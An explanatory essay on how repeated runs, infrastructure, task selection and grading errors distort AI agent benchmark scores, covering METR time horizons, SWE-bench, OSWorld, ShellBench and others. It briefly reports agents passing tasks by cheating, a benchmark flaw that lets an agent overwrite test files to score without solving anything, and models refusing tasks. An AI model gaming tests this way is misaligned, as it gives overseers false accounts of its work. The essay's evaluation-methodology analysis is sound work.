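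Nobody can calculate pass^k from a suite's overall pass rate. GPT-5 passed 57.6% of OSWorld runs in another part of that study, and 0.576³ is 19%, but its measured pass^3 was 45.4%. Many tasks are nearly certain successes or failures for a given agent, and those don't behave like independent tosses of one coin. The calculation has to start with each task. If *c* of a task's *N* runs succeeded, the unbiased estimates are

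pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*) and pass@k = 1 − C(*N* − *c*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 8 successes in 10 runs, pass^3 is 56/120, or 46.7%. Cubing the observed 80% gives 51.2%, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut is too high on average.

These measures also give *w*, because pass@2 minus pass@1 equals the average of *q*(1 − *q*). For the GPT-4 agent on SWE-bench Lite, the difference is 23.9% − 17.9%, so *w* is about 0.06 and the score should vary by about 1.4 points between repeats of the suite. The six observed scores varied by only 0.5 points, probably partly by luck, and a researcher who relied on them would have underestimated the noise.

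An improvement can show up in one measure but not another. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after fine-tuning on about 500 business tasks. The pass rate rose in all five business areas, by 4 to 14.5 points, but the 95% intervals for the overall difference at pass@5 and pass@20 included zero. Fine-tuning seems to have made the agent succeed more often on tasks it could already sometimes solve, but there was little sign that it could solve new ones.

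In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models are more consistent. They ran 15 models released over two years five times per task, on GAIA and on 26 τ-bench airline tasks that other researchers had checked for errors. They score each task's consistency as (2*q* − 1)², where *q* is the probability of passing, so the score is 1 if the outcome never changes and 0 if the model passes half the time. The average over tasks equals 1 − 4*w*, where *w* is the run-to-run part of the variance. Consistency remained modest even for frontier models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. A model that fails every run also scores 1, so high consistency doesn't imply competence, but the results give no reason to skip repeated runs for newer models.

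### Why the same agent gets different results

Some of the variation comes from deliberate randomness. A setting called *temperature* controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely one. Even then, tiny rounding differences, which depend on the hardware and how the server groups requests, change some choices.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that setting the temperature to zero did not make scores more consistent. The standard deviation rose for four of their six model-scaffold pairs and stayed the same for the other two. The change also affected how well some agents performed. DeepSWE-preview's score in the simpler of the two scaffolds fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

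Small differences early in a run can change its outcome. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature zero produced the same 93 tokens while working on a bug in Django, a web framework. The next words were "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and later put new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory and fixed the bug.

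Unclear tasks add more variation. If an instruction has two reasonable readings and the grader accepts only one, an agent may pass or fail depending on which reading it follows. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote OSWorld's instructions to spell out what counts as success. Pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi 2.5.

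Most of this was a gain in the ordinary pass rate. The gap between the pass rate and pass^3 narrowed from 12.2 points to 10.5 for GPT-5 and from 9.0 to 5.8 for Claude, but it widened for Kimi. The rewriting also drew on the grading scripts, so the new instructions may have contained hints. Still, the Claude result suggests that editing the tasks in a small suite can remove some noise, and this may be cheaper than running them many more times.

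### Machines and time limits

The scores of agents that write and run programs also depend on the tester's computers. A correct solution can fail because the machine runs out of memory or a slow processor pushes the run past its time limit.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the fewest resources (*p* < 0.01). On a suite of 50 tasks, 6 points equals three tasks. Repeating the runs on the same machines can't remove this error, because every repeat has the same resource limits. Testing two agents under the same conditions cancels only the part of the error that affects both equally, and an agent that tends to start larger programs will lose more from a tight memory limit.

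Scores can also change with the time and number of trials allowed. Momeni and colleagues gave GLM 5.3 Flash two hours and up to 40 trial evaluations for each of 16 open-ended design tasks, then repeated the tasks with four hours and up to 60 trials. The average score rose from 0.098 to 0.150, and the number of valid designs from three to six. Scores went up on four tasks and down on two. They ran each task only once under each set of limits, so some of the change may be due to chance.

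To reduce this problem, the developers of Terminal-Bench version 4.0 set its limits by experiment. They ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than they should need, then looked for a reasonable setting that didn't affect the score. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Sediqin and colleagues exclude runs that failed for technical reasons, such as exhausted credit or a crashed test environment, before they judge whether an agent's results are stable. That is sensible if the exclusion rule applies equally to every agent.

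### How to spend a fixed number of runs

Suppose an evaluator can afford *B* runs in total. Since *B* = *nN*, the variance for the task population becomes

*τ*²/*n* + *w*/*B*.

Once the evaluator has chosen *B*, only the number of different tasks matters. If good tasks are plentiful, the best plan is to run as many different ones as possible, once each.

Usually they aren't, because someone has to write and check them. If a new task costs *c*(task) and a run costs *c*(run), the variance for a given budget is lowest with

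*N* = √((*w*/*τ*²) × (*c*(task)/*c*(run)))

runs per task. With the variances from Sediqin and colleagues, *w*/*τ*² is 0.28. If writing a task costs about as much as a run, one run per task is best. If it costs as much as 100 runs, the answer is about five. A run of a τ-bench airline task costs about 44 cents at the median, so a task that takes an expert an hour to write could easily cost that much. Repeating a small suite a few times can therefore be a reasonable use of money even for a claim about the wider population, though it leaves most of the task-sampling error in place.

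If a claim concerns only the tasks already in the suite, the most precise average for a fixed total number of runs comes from running each task in proportion to √(*q*(1 − *q*)), rather than the same number of times. Here *q* is the task's chance of success, and the formula gives the standard deviation of one run. A task with a 50% chance of success should get 2.3 times as many runs as one with a 95% chance, and a task whose outcome never changes needs only one.

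Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JUSTRUA*, used a simple version of this idea. They tested designs for agents in which GPT-6 Astra controls a two-armed robot in a simulator, on a suite of 42 tasks scored from 0 to 100. The official evaluation takes 2,100 attempts, which was too expensive to repeat for every design, so they used a shorter one with 111. To design it, they ran the whole suite eight times, with a new arrangement of objects each time, and looked for tasks on which their starting agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. From these they selected the 23 tasks where partial success earns at most half marks, so one near miss changes the score a lot. The shorter evaluation gives each of these tasks four attempts and each of the other 19 one.

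The 23 tasks accounted for about 95% of the task-level variance in the overall score. One attempt at every task gives a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Four attempts divide the variance from the 23 tasks by four and leave the other 5% unchanged, so the new standard deviation should be

4.8 × √(0.95/4 + 0.05) = 2.6 points.

That matches what Wang and colleagues found by resampling their eight rounds. Running every task four times would take 168 attempts and give 2.4 points, while running each three times would take 126 and give about 2.8. They average the attempts within each task first, so tasks with more attempts don't count more in the score.

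The 2.6 estimate is probably a little optimistic, because Wang and colleagues used the same eight rounds to choose the tasks and to estimate the benefit. A different agent could also be erratic on other tasks. The attempts were not exact repeats, since the objects moved each time. Scores at two levels of reasoning effort had a correlation of 0.84 over the eight rounds, which suggests that some arrangements were harder than others. Wang and colleagues therefore test every design on the same fixed arrangements, so that differences in difficulty partly cancel in comparisons.

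The precision is enough to support the main result, because the complete set of changes raised the score from 29.7 to 50.3, far more than chance would explain. But one of those changes, giving the model compact readings from the robot's sensors, raised it only from 38.0 to 39.8. That is less than one standard deviation, so 111 attempts are too few to tell whether the readings helped.

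## How the choice of tasks changes the reported accuracy

Many of the reasons people pick tasks for a curated suite are related to how hard the tasks are for agents. Statisticians call the resulting error *selection bias*. Running the suite again doesn't correct it, and error bars don't account for it because they are calculated as if the tasks were drawn at random.

Suppose task *i* in the population has a chance *π*ᵢ of ending up in the suite, and the agent passes it with probability *q*ᵢ. The suite's expected pass rate is then approximately

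mean(*πq*) / mean(*π*) = *μ* + Cov(*π*, *q*) / mean(*π*),

where *μ* is the agent's pass rate on the whole population. The last term is the bias. It is positive if easy tasks are more likely to get in, negative if hard tasks are, and zero if every task has the same chance. The number of tasks doesn't appear in it, so a larger suite chosen by the same rule only has a smaller standard error around the same wrong value.

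### One agent, two pass rates

Suppose a company's staff sent 400 requests to an AI agent last quarter, and two teams each build a suite of 50 tasks from them. Team A takes requests whose results a script can check, which excludes tasks that need human judgement to grade. Team B wants to see differences between good agents, so it takes few easy lookups.

| Kind of request | Requests | Agent's pass rate | Tasks in suite A | Tasks in suite B |
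|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking something up | 200 | 90% | 35 | 10 |
| Changing several records | 120 | 50% | 15 | 20 |
| Making a judgement call | 80 | 20% | 0 | 20 |
| All | 400 | 64% | 50 | 50 |

The agent should pass 39 tasks in suite A and 23 in suite B, so one team reports 78% and the other 46%. The standard 95% confidence intervals are about 67% to 89% for suite A and 32% to 60% for suite B. They don't overlap, and neither contains the 64% that the agent achieves on the company's actual requests.

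The choice of tasks can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second agent passes 75% of the lookups, 50% of the record changes and 50% of the judgement calls, or 62.5% of all requests. Its expected score is 67.5% on suite A, below the first agent's 78%, and 55% on suite B, above the first agent's 46%.

### Which way each rule moves the score

Keeping tasks that current models fail lowers the score. In a note on the limits of its own work, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, says benchmark developers usually make tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two.

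Keeping only the tasks a model fails lowers that model's score more than other models' scores. In a hypothetical task population from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent passes three quarters of the tasks 20% of the time and the rest 80% of the time, for an overall rate of 35%. If developers run the agent once on each task and keep the ones it fails, 12 out of every 13 kept tasks are hard, and the agent's expected score on a fresh run is about 25%. An equally good agent with unrelated strengths would still be expected to score 35%. Real models tend to fail the same tasks, so the second agent's artificial lead would be smaller, but the filter can change rankings as well as scores.

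A suite's reported score also drops when its maintainers make it harder. *Terminal-Bench*, the paper on version 2.0 of the suite of the same name, called it a "carefully curated hard benchmark" and reported that frontier agents scored below 65%. After many of the tasks became too easy, the maintainers released version 3.0 with 74 harder ones. The best models at its launch scored about 34%, even though they were newer than the ones in the paper.

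Dropping or repairing tasks that seem unfair usually raises the score. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of version 2.0's 89 tasks. After the repairs, scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents, but the agents' ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958.

The ranking was less stable when the maintainers moved from version 3.0 to 4.0. They removed eight tasks: two that the latest models always solved, two that models refused to do, two with public solutions, and two with quality or compatibility problems. They also revised about 20 tasks and gave agents a flat eight hours per task. Claude Opus 5 rose from 42.7% to 53.9%. Claude Fable 5 rose from 34.1% to 44.5% and overtook GPT-5.6 Sol, which rose from 34.6% to 37.3%.

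The removals can't explain most of Opus 5's rise. Even if it had failed all eight removed tasks, taking them out would have raised its score only to 47.9%. At least 6 points of the rise must have come from the revisions, the longer time limit or chance. The maintainers treat scores from the two versions as not comparable. They changed the first digit of the version number because, under their numbering rules, that means users should run everything again.

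Repairing a task suite makes its scores more valid when someone has found an actual fault in a task, but developers may mistake agents' failure for evidence of a fault. Suppose every agent fails the same 5 of 50 tasks and the developers drop them as unsolvable. The score of an agent that passed 30 tasks then rises from 60% to 67%. If the five tasks were hard but solvable, the new score is inflated. The ranking of current agents stays the same, since they all failed those tasks, but the first agent able to solve them will get no credit. Removing tasks that models refuse has a similar effect and favours the models that refuse most often.

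Choosing tasks that are easy to check probably raises the score too. If a company can grade a kind of task automatically, it can also train a model on it by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for each success. METR argues in its note on limits that gradable tasks will therefore tend to overstate real-world performance, unless their makers can build more realistic ones than the AI companies train on. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress accelerated on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on work that is harder to verify.

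When a suite is built from an agent's past failures, such as the bug reports Anthropic recommends as a source of tasks, that agent starts with a low score, and a later run can show an improvement that never happened. In the imaginary population above, the agent scored 0% on the kept tasks because only its failures were kept, and it would score about 25% on a rerun with nothing changed. Developers can avoid this error by rerunning the old agent alongside the new one. Bug reports also include only the failures that somebody noticed, so they are unlikely to include wrong answers that looked right.

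Writing many variants of one problem can raise or lower the score, because each variant adds another pass if the agent is good at that problem and another failure if it isn't.

### METR's time horizons

METR's suite is the best-documented example of this, because METR has published how its estimates changed as the tasks changed. METR reports a *time horizon* instead of a pass rate. This measure, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent is predicted to complete with 50% probability. It doesn't measure how long the agent itself works, and agents are usually much faster than people on tasks they can do.

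METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each agent attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and METR fits the curve

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*))),

where *t* is the human time for the task. The fit gives each agent a time horizon *h* and a slope *β*, which determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. This is nearly the same curve as in item response theory, with human time standing in for difficulty.

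A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours may always succeed on some two-hour tasks and always fail on others. METR's current page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people from 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The reported accuracy therefore depends heavily on which tasks of that length are in the suite.

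The suite has 228 tasks in about 80 families. A family contains 1 to 20 similar tasks, and METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 20 therefore counts about 4.5 times as much as a single unrelated task, instead of 20 times. A METR staff analysis from March 2026 found that removing these weights changes the estimates by less than 10%.

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a three-stage bootstrap that resamples the families, then the tasks within each family, then the runs of each task, and refits the curve each time. Resampling whole families avoids treating a large group of variants as independent evidence. The interval shows how far the horizon might move if METR had written other families of the same kind, but not how it would change if METR had chosen a different kind of task.

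### When the suite changed

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave estimates from a revised suite. METR added 73 tasks that had since passed its quality checks, removed 15 and updated 53. The updates and removals mostly dealt with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring, and tasks that agents could pass by cheating.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or longer | 14 | 31 |
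| Of those, timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| Horizon of GPT-4 (the 1106 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Horizon of GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

When METR updated its task pool, the old model's time horizon fell by 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, so progress looked faster. METR also switched to new software for running the tests, but found that this explained a relatively small part of the change. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and calls this a natural result of updating the pool without "rigid selection criteria".

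Most of the new estimates fell inside the old intervals. This is weaker support than it seems, because those intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, while the two versions share most of their tasks.

### Five tasks and five hours

Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest time horizon of any model when METR's staff examined it in March 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Most of METR's task suite is private, but 34 of the 228 tasks have public statements and solutions. Excluding these tasks, a sensible precaution against contamination, changed the horizon by 5% to 10% for most models but cut it by 40% for Opus 4.6, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

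Five public tasks accounted for almost all of this difference. One involves finding a formula that fits some data. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 83% of its runs on that task, and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, succeeded in none. The other four come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the success rates on those tasks rose from 0% to 100%, 25% to 100%, 25% to 86%, and 50% to 100%.

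Contamination probably does not explain the gap between the two suites. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The RE-Bench tasks involve making something as fast or as accurate as possible, and Opus 4.6 is also strong on other tasks of this kind. All five RE-Bench tasks are public, so the private-only suite has no such tasks. Both suites are defensible, but their estimates differ by almost five hours.

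METR's Joel Becker said in an interview that adding or removing a single task could move the time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting error, which lowered the estimate to 12 hours. Lee gives the 95% interval as 5 to 66 hours.

The estimate is so sensitive because the suite has few tasks that Opus 4.6 fails. The staff analysis implies an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which together with the 12-hour horizon gives a *β* of about 0.6. With this *β*, the curve predicts 81% success on one-hour tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks, which are about the longest in the suite. Because the suite lacks longer tasks that would show at what length the model almost always fails, the results on short tasks strongly affect where the curve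 crosses 50%.

Better results on easy tasks can perversely lower a model's time horizon. When METR's staff changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every run of every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few real failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve of success rate against task length, so it extended further toward long tasks.

Other ways of fitting the curve lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%, and errors in the human times may also inflate those horizons. In the staff analysis, the choice of tasks is still the largest source of uncertainty, often changing the estimate by a factor of two in either direction. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it put a notice on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

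Longer tasks would help, but measuring how long people take to complete them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month away from their jobs. Cost therefore also affects which tasks are selected, and it excludes the long ones needed to evaluate the newest agents.

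### Fourteen tasks, and the reply

Critics had raised the problem before the suite ran out of hard tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 forum post, pointed out that the best models' horizons that year were between one and four hours, where the original suite had only 14 tasks. The post objected to people basing investment decisions and research priorities on so few tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, yet its horizon was 59 minutes. It had failed all six of the tasks that take two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests.

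The topics are also public, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems, without making the model better at other long tasks. The post doesn't accuse anyone of doing this deliberately. But AI companies have other reasons to train on such work, and the horizon would overstate their models' general progress whether or not they meant to raise it.

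METR's staff largely accept the point about small numbers, but reply that the trend is more reliable than any single estimate on it. One of the original paper's main authors wrote that the important result was the slope, "not the exact time horizon of any particular model", and that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Another employee responded to the post's complaint about the logistic curve by fitting a cruder curve, which still showed exponential growth.

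The horizon grew from about two seconds for GPT-2 to twelve hours for Opus 4.6, a factor of 21,600, or a little over 14 doublings. If the last estimate is wrong by a factor of two, the error is one doubling in 14, which changes the average doubling time by about 7%. At one doubling every 131 days, a single recent year contains fewer than three doublings, so the same error is more than a third of the total. The choice of a few tasks therefore has little effect on the long trend, but it could undermine a claim that progress sped up in the past year.

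A reanalysis from November 2026, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, came to a similar conclusion about the human times. It allowed for the uncertainty in those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, a bias that could change the doubling time.

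The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

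These reanalyses all use METR's own tasks, so they can't show whether tasks from other kinds of work would give similar results. METR has partly tested this and found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with very different horizon lengths. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. The choice of field therefore affects horizon length far more than any choice among software tasks.

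### METR's new suite

On November 20, 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

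For the update, METR also tested models on work that is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A suite limited to automatically checkable tasks would have missed both results. The results come from a few tasks chosen by METR, so they support the view that a preference for checkable tasks makes agents look better, but they don't measure by how much.

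### A suite built from ten million requests

Developers can base tasks on records of what people ask agents to do, instead of asking experts to think of them. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) built 100 everyday tasks for *ShellBench* from 10,456,576 requests that users of personal AI assistants had agreed to share for research.

A program sorted the requests into clusters by meaning. GPT-6.1 Sol then read 100 requests from each of the 250 largest clusters, classified 233 of the clusters as coherent, and wrote a short scenario for each of those. Developers turned scenarios into tasks with realistic files, emails and simulated apps. The workspaces for tasks that a model grades have a median of 188 files. Two people had to approve each workspace, and two senior reviewers had to approve each finished task.

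This fixes an important weakness of most curated suites because the authors can say what population the topics come from. The topics reflect what many people ask for rather than what a benchmark developer finds interesting or what last year's models failed at. Critics can also dispute the choice of population directly.

But only the topics come from the population. The developers invented the files, the conflicting records and the exact demands, which largely determine how hard a task is. In one task, the user wants a restaurant for the evening and asks which files settled the budget and timing. Across all models and scaffolds, 828 of 846 runs chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed only because they didn't name the required sources. In 77 of the 100 tasks, the agent must name files it used or the record that settled a conflict. It seems unlikely that three quarters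 of ordinary requests to an assistant include such a demand.

As part of the selection, an automated check before the final review also assessed each task's difficulty and fairness, using trial runs by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Both are among the 19 models the suite ranks, so any filtering based on their results could affect their rankings. GPT-6.1 Sol, which came third, also grades 90 of the tasks.

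The pass rate isn't an estimate for the ten million requests either. Rare requests never reached the 250 largest clusters, and every task counts equally, however common the request behind it. With the cluster sizes, the authors could correct the second problem by weighting. In the company example above, Team B can weight its three categories by their real shares and get

0.5 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 64%,

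which is the right answer, with a standard error of about 6 points. Team A can't do this, because it has no judgement calls to weight. Weighting also fails if the tasks within a category are harder or easier than the real requests, which is a serious concern when developers write them from scratch. And outsiders can't check how well the tasks match the requests, since the data are private.

The suite has only 100 tasks, whatever their origin, so its scores are imprecise. Koc and colleagues ran 84,600 attempts and report GPT-6 Astra's score in one scaffold as 65.3% ± 0.6, but that margin covers only the variation between three rounds of attempts at the same tasks. Astra's overall rates for passing a single run, at least one of three runs, and all three runs (62.5%, 75.1% and 48.8%) imply a variance between tasks of about 0.147. With 100 tasks, that gives a standard error of √(0.147/100), or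 3.8 points, even if the tasks were a random sample. The three best models' averages are within 1.1 points of each other. Comparing the models task by task would cancel part of the error, but the published averages can't establish which of the three is best at everyday tasks.

Larger score differences between models are more reliable. For the typical model, the best scaffold scored 8.3 points higher than the worst, while the 18 models tested in all five scaffolds spanned 47.9 points within the typical scaffold. Among the five best models, the scaffold changed the score by 9.6 points, and the models spanned 7.9. The narrower span is partly a selection effect, because models picked for having the highest scores will have scores that are close together.

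Benchmark designers have less to invent when they build tasks from complete recordings of real work. Machine Heart's *Building the First Real‑World CLI Workflow Benchmark from 80K Human Terminal Recordings* describes TerminalWorld, a suite of 1,530 command-line tasks that a program generated from more than 80,000 sessions recorded by developers. Generating tasks automatically also makes a much larger suite practical. However, the developers chose which sessions to record, and these may be tidier than their ordinary work.

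## Whether exact-match scoring understates or overstates success

Even if a suite's tasks represent real work well, its score is only as accurate as its grader. A grader can fail correct work (*false rejection*) or pass incorrect work (*false acceptance*). Exact-match scoring makes both errors, so whether it understates or overstates success depends on the suite and on the agent's ability.

### What the graders compare

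The simplest graders compare text. A whole-string match passes an answer only if it equals the stored one, so a correct answer can fail because of one extra word. A substring match passes any response that contains the stored answer, so an agent can pass by listing every possibility.

GAIA, whose questions have short factual answers, uses a looser string match. If the stored answer is a number, the scoring script strips currency signs, percent signs and commas from the agent's answer and compares the values. It compares lists item by item, and for other text it ignores capitalization, spaces and punctuation. An answer of "$1,250" matches a stored 1250, but a rounded number still fails.

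Software suites such as SWE-bench use *hidden tests*, which the agent never sees. Each task comes from a real bug report, and the tests come from the developers' fix. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while others check that the rest of the program still works. The agent's code has to pass them all.

τ-bench and OSWorld check the final state of a database or computer. This lets an agent reach the goal by any route, but the stored state has to cover every acceptable outcome. Anthropic gives an example from τ²-bench, in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the task's authors had planned. The grader failed it.

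### How the two errors combine

Suppose an agent truly succeeds on a share *t* of its runs. The grader accepts a share *a* of the correct work and a share *b* of the incorrect work. The observed pass rate is then

*p* = *t* × *a* + (1 − *t*) × *b*.

If the true rate is 70% and the grader accepts 85% of correct work and 3% of incorrect work, the observed rate is

0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.03 = 60.4%.

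Adding tasks doesn't help, because the score stays centred on 60.4% however many there are.

Whether exact-match scoring understates or overstates success depends on the agent's true success rate. This grader marks 15% of an agent's successes as failures and 3% of its failures as successes, so it overstates success when the true rate is below one in six and understates it when the true rate is higher. An agent with a true rate of 5% would score about 7%, while one with a true rate of 95% would score about 81%.

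Anyone who knows *a* and *b* can recover the true rate by solving for *t*:

*t* = (*p* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*) = (0.604 − 0.03) / (0.85 − 0.03) = 70%.

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by 0.82 also raises the standard error on 50 tasks from 6.9 points to 8.4. The rates used in the correction are usually uncertain too. If *a* could be anywhere from 80% to 90%, the corrected score could be anywhere from 75% to 66%.

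Rankings are safer. A true gap of 10 points between two agents shrinks to 8.2 points, but the order stays right if *a* and *b* are the same for both agents. Sometimes *a* and *b* differ between agents. Anthropic reports that agents on several tasks in METR's suite were told to reach a stated threshold, but the grader required them to exceed it. Claude models followed the instruction and lost marks to models that ignored it.

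Most published audits start from the verdicts and check how many of them were wrong. That gives the true rate by another route:

*t* = *p* × (share of passes that are correct) + (1 − *p*) × (share of failures that are correct).

In the example, 98.5% of the passes are correct, but so are 26.5% of the failures. An auditor who read only the failures would conclude that the grader was far too harsh, while one who read only the passes would find almost no errors. Auditing only failures can raise a score but never lower it, and auditing only passes does the reverse. Many of the audits below checked only passes or only failures.

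### Correct work that fails

Most of Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench, a well-known case of false rejection, came from a change of scaffold rather than from repairs to the benchmark. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the benchmark's team, reports the two effects separately. Switching to the Claude Code scaffold raised the score by 36 points, from 42% to 78%, under the original grading. Correcting the verdicts on eight tasks and removing a ninth, which depended on a dataset that was no longer online, added the other 17 points.

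The team ran each paper's code three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval around the three results. When all three runs gave the same number, the interval had zero width, so the grader marked correct but rounded answers wrong. In Anthropic's example, it rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991….

These faults did little harm when CORE-Bench was new and the best agents scored about 20%. The original grader accepted roughly 82% of the work by Opus 4.5 that people later judged correct (78/95). At that rate, an agent with a true success rate of 20% loses less than 4 percentage points. Stronger agents also find correct methods that the graders weren't written to accept, so the acceptance rate *a* can fall as agents improve.

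Hidden tests have a different weakness, because developers wrote them to check one particular fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found material flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems.

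The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a *narrow test*, which requires a particular implementation. One problem is to make a diagram tool in Pylint, a Python checker, read type hints. The developers' fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, but that name isn't in the problem description. A working solution that gives the function another name, or doesn't need it, makes the tests crash before they check anything.

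Another 18.8% had *wide tests*, which check for things the description doesn't ask for. In one problem from the mathematics library SymPy, the developers had fixed three faults in one function at once. The description covers only one, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described fault and failed on the other two.

The 59.4% figure covers 138 problems that OpenAI picked because they were hard to pass. Unfair tests make a problem hard to pass, so the figure doesn't apply to all 500 problems in the suite. About 82 of the 138 were flawed, which is 16% of the suite. The other 362 problems were consistently solved by o3, so their tests accept at least some solutions that a model can find. They may still contain flaws, but probably far fewer of this kind. The figure also counts problems, not runs, and a flawed test lowers an agent's score only when the agent's work was otherwise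 correct.

OpenAI had already cleaned up the benchmark once to create SWE-bench Verified, when it had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500, partly to remove unfair tests. Careful review before running any agents evidently misses many flaws.

The rate of false rejection also varies a lot between graders. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 recorded failures of agents that operate websites and desktop software. The agent had done the task correctly in 10.7% of them, and the task was broken in another 4.7%.

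| Suite | What the grader checks | Failures examined | Correct work | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Answers, addresses and page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| OSWorld | Final state of the computer | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| VisualWebArena | Answers, addresses, pages and images | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records in a business database | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answer against a stored answer | 23 | 0 | 5 |

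One OSWorld task asks for the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for a restaurant got an error on one search engine and then a CAPTCHA on another. The counts for individual suites are small, but it makes sense that structured records are easier to check than free-form answers.

If an agent scores 60% and 10.7% of its failures were actually correct, counting them would add about 4 points to its score. That assumes all its passes were correct, which this audit could not test because it included only failures.

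### Incorrect work that passes

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, assessed ten popular agent benchmarks against a checklist and found faults in how seven of them decide whether a run succeeded. The clearest cases mostly make scores too high, but one goes the other way:

| Suite | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench Airline | An agent that does nothing passes the impossible requests | Up to 38 points too high |
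| SWE-Lancer | An agent can overwrite the test files | Up to 100% with no task solved |
| KernelBench | Test inputs vary in value, but not in shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

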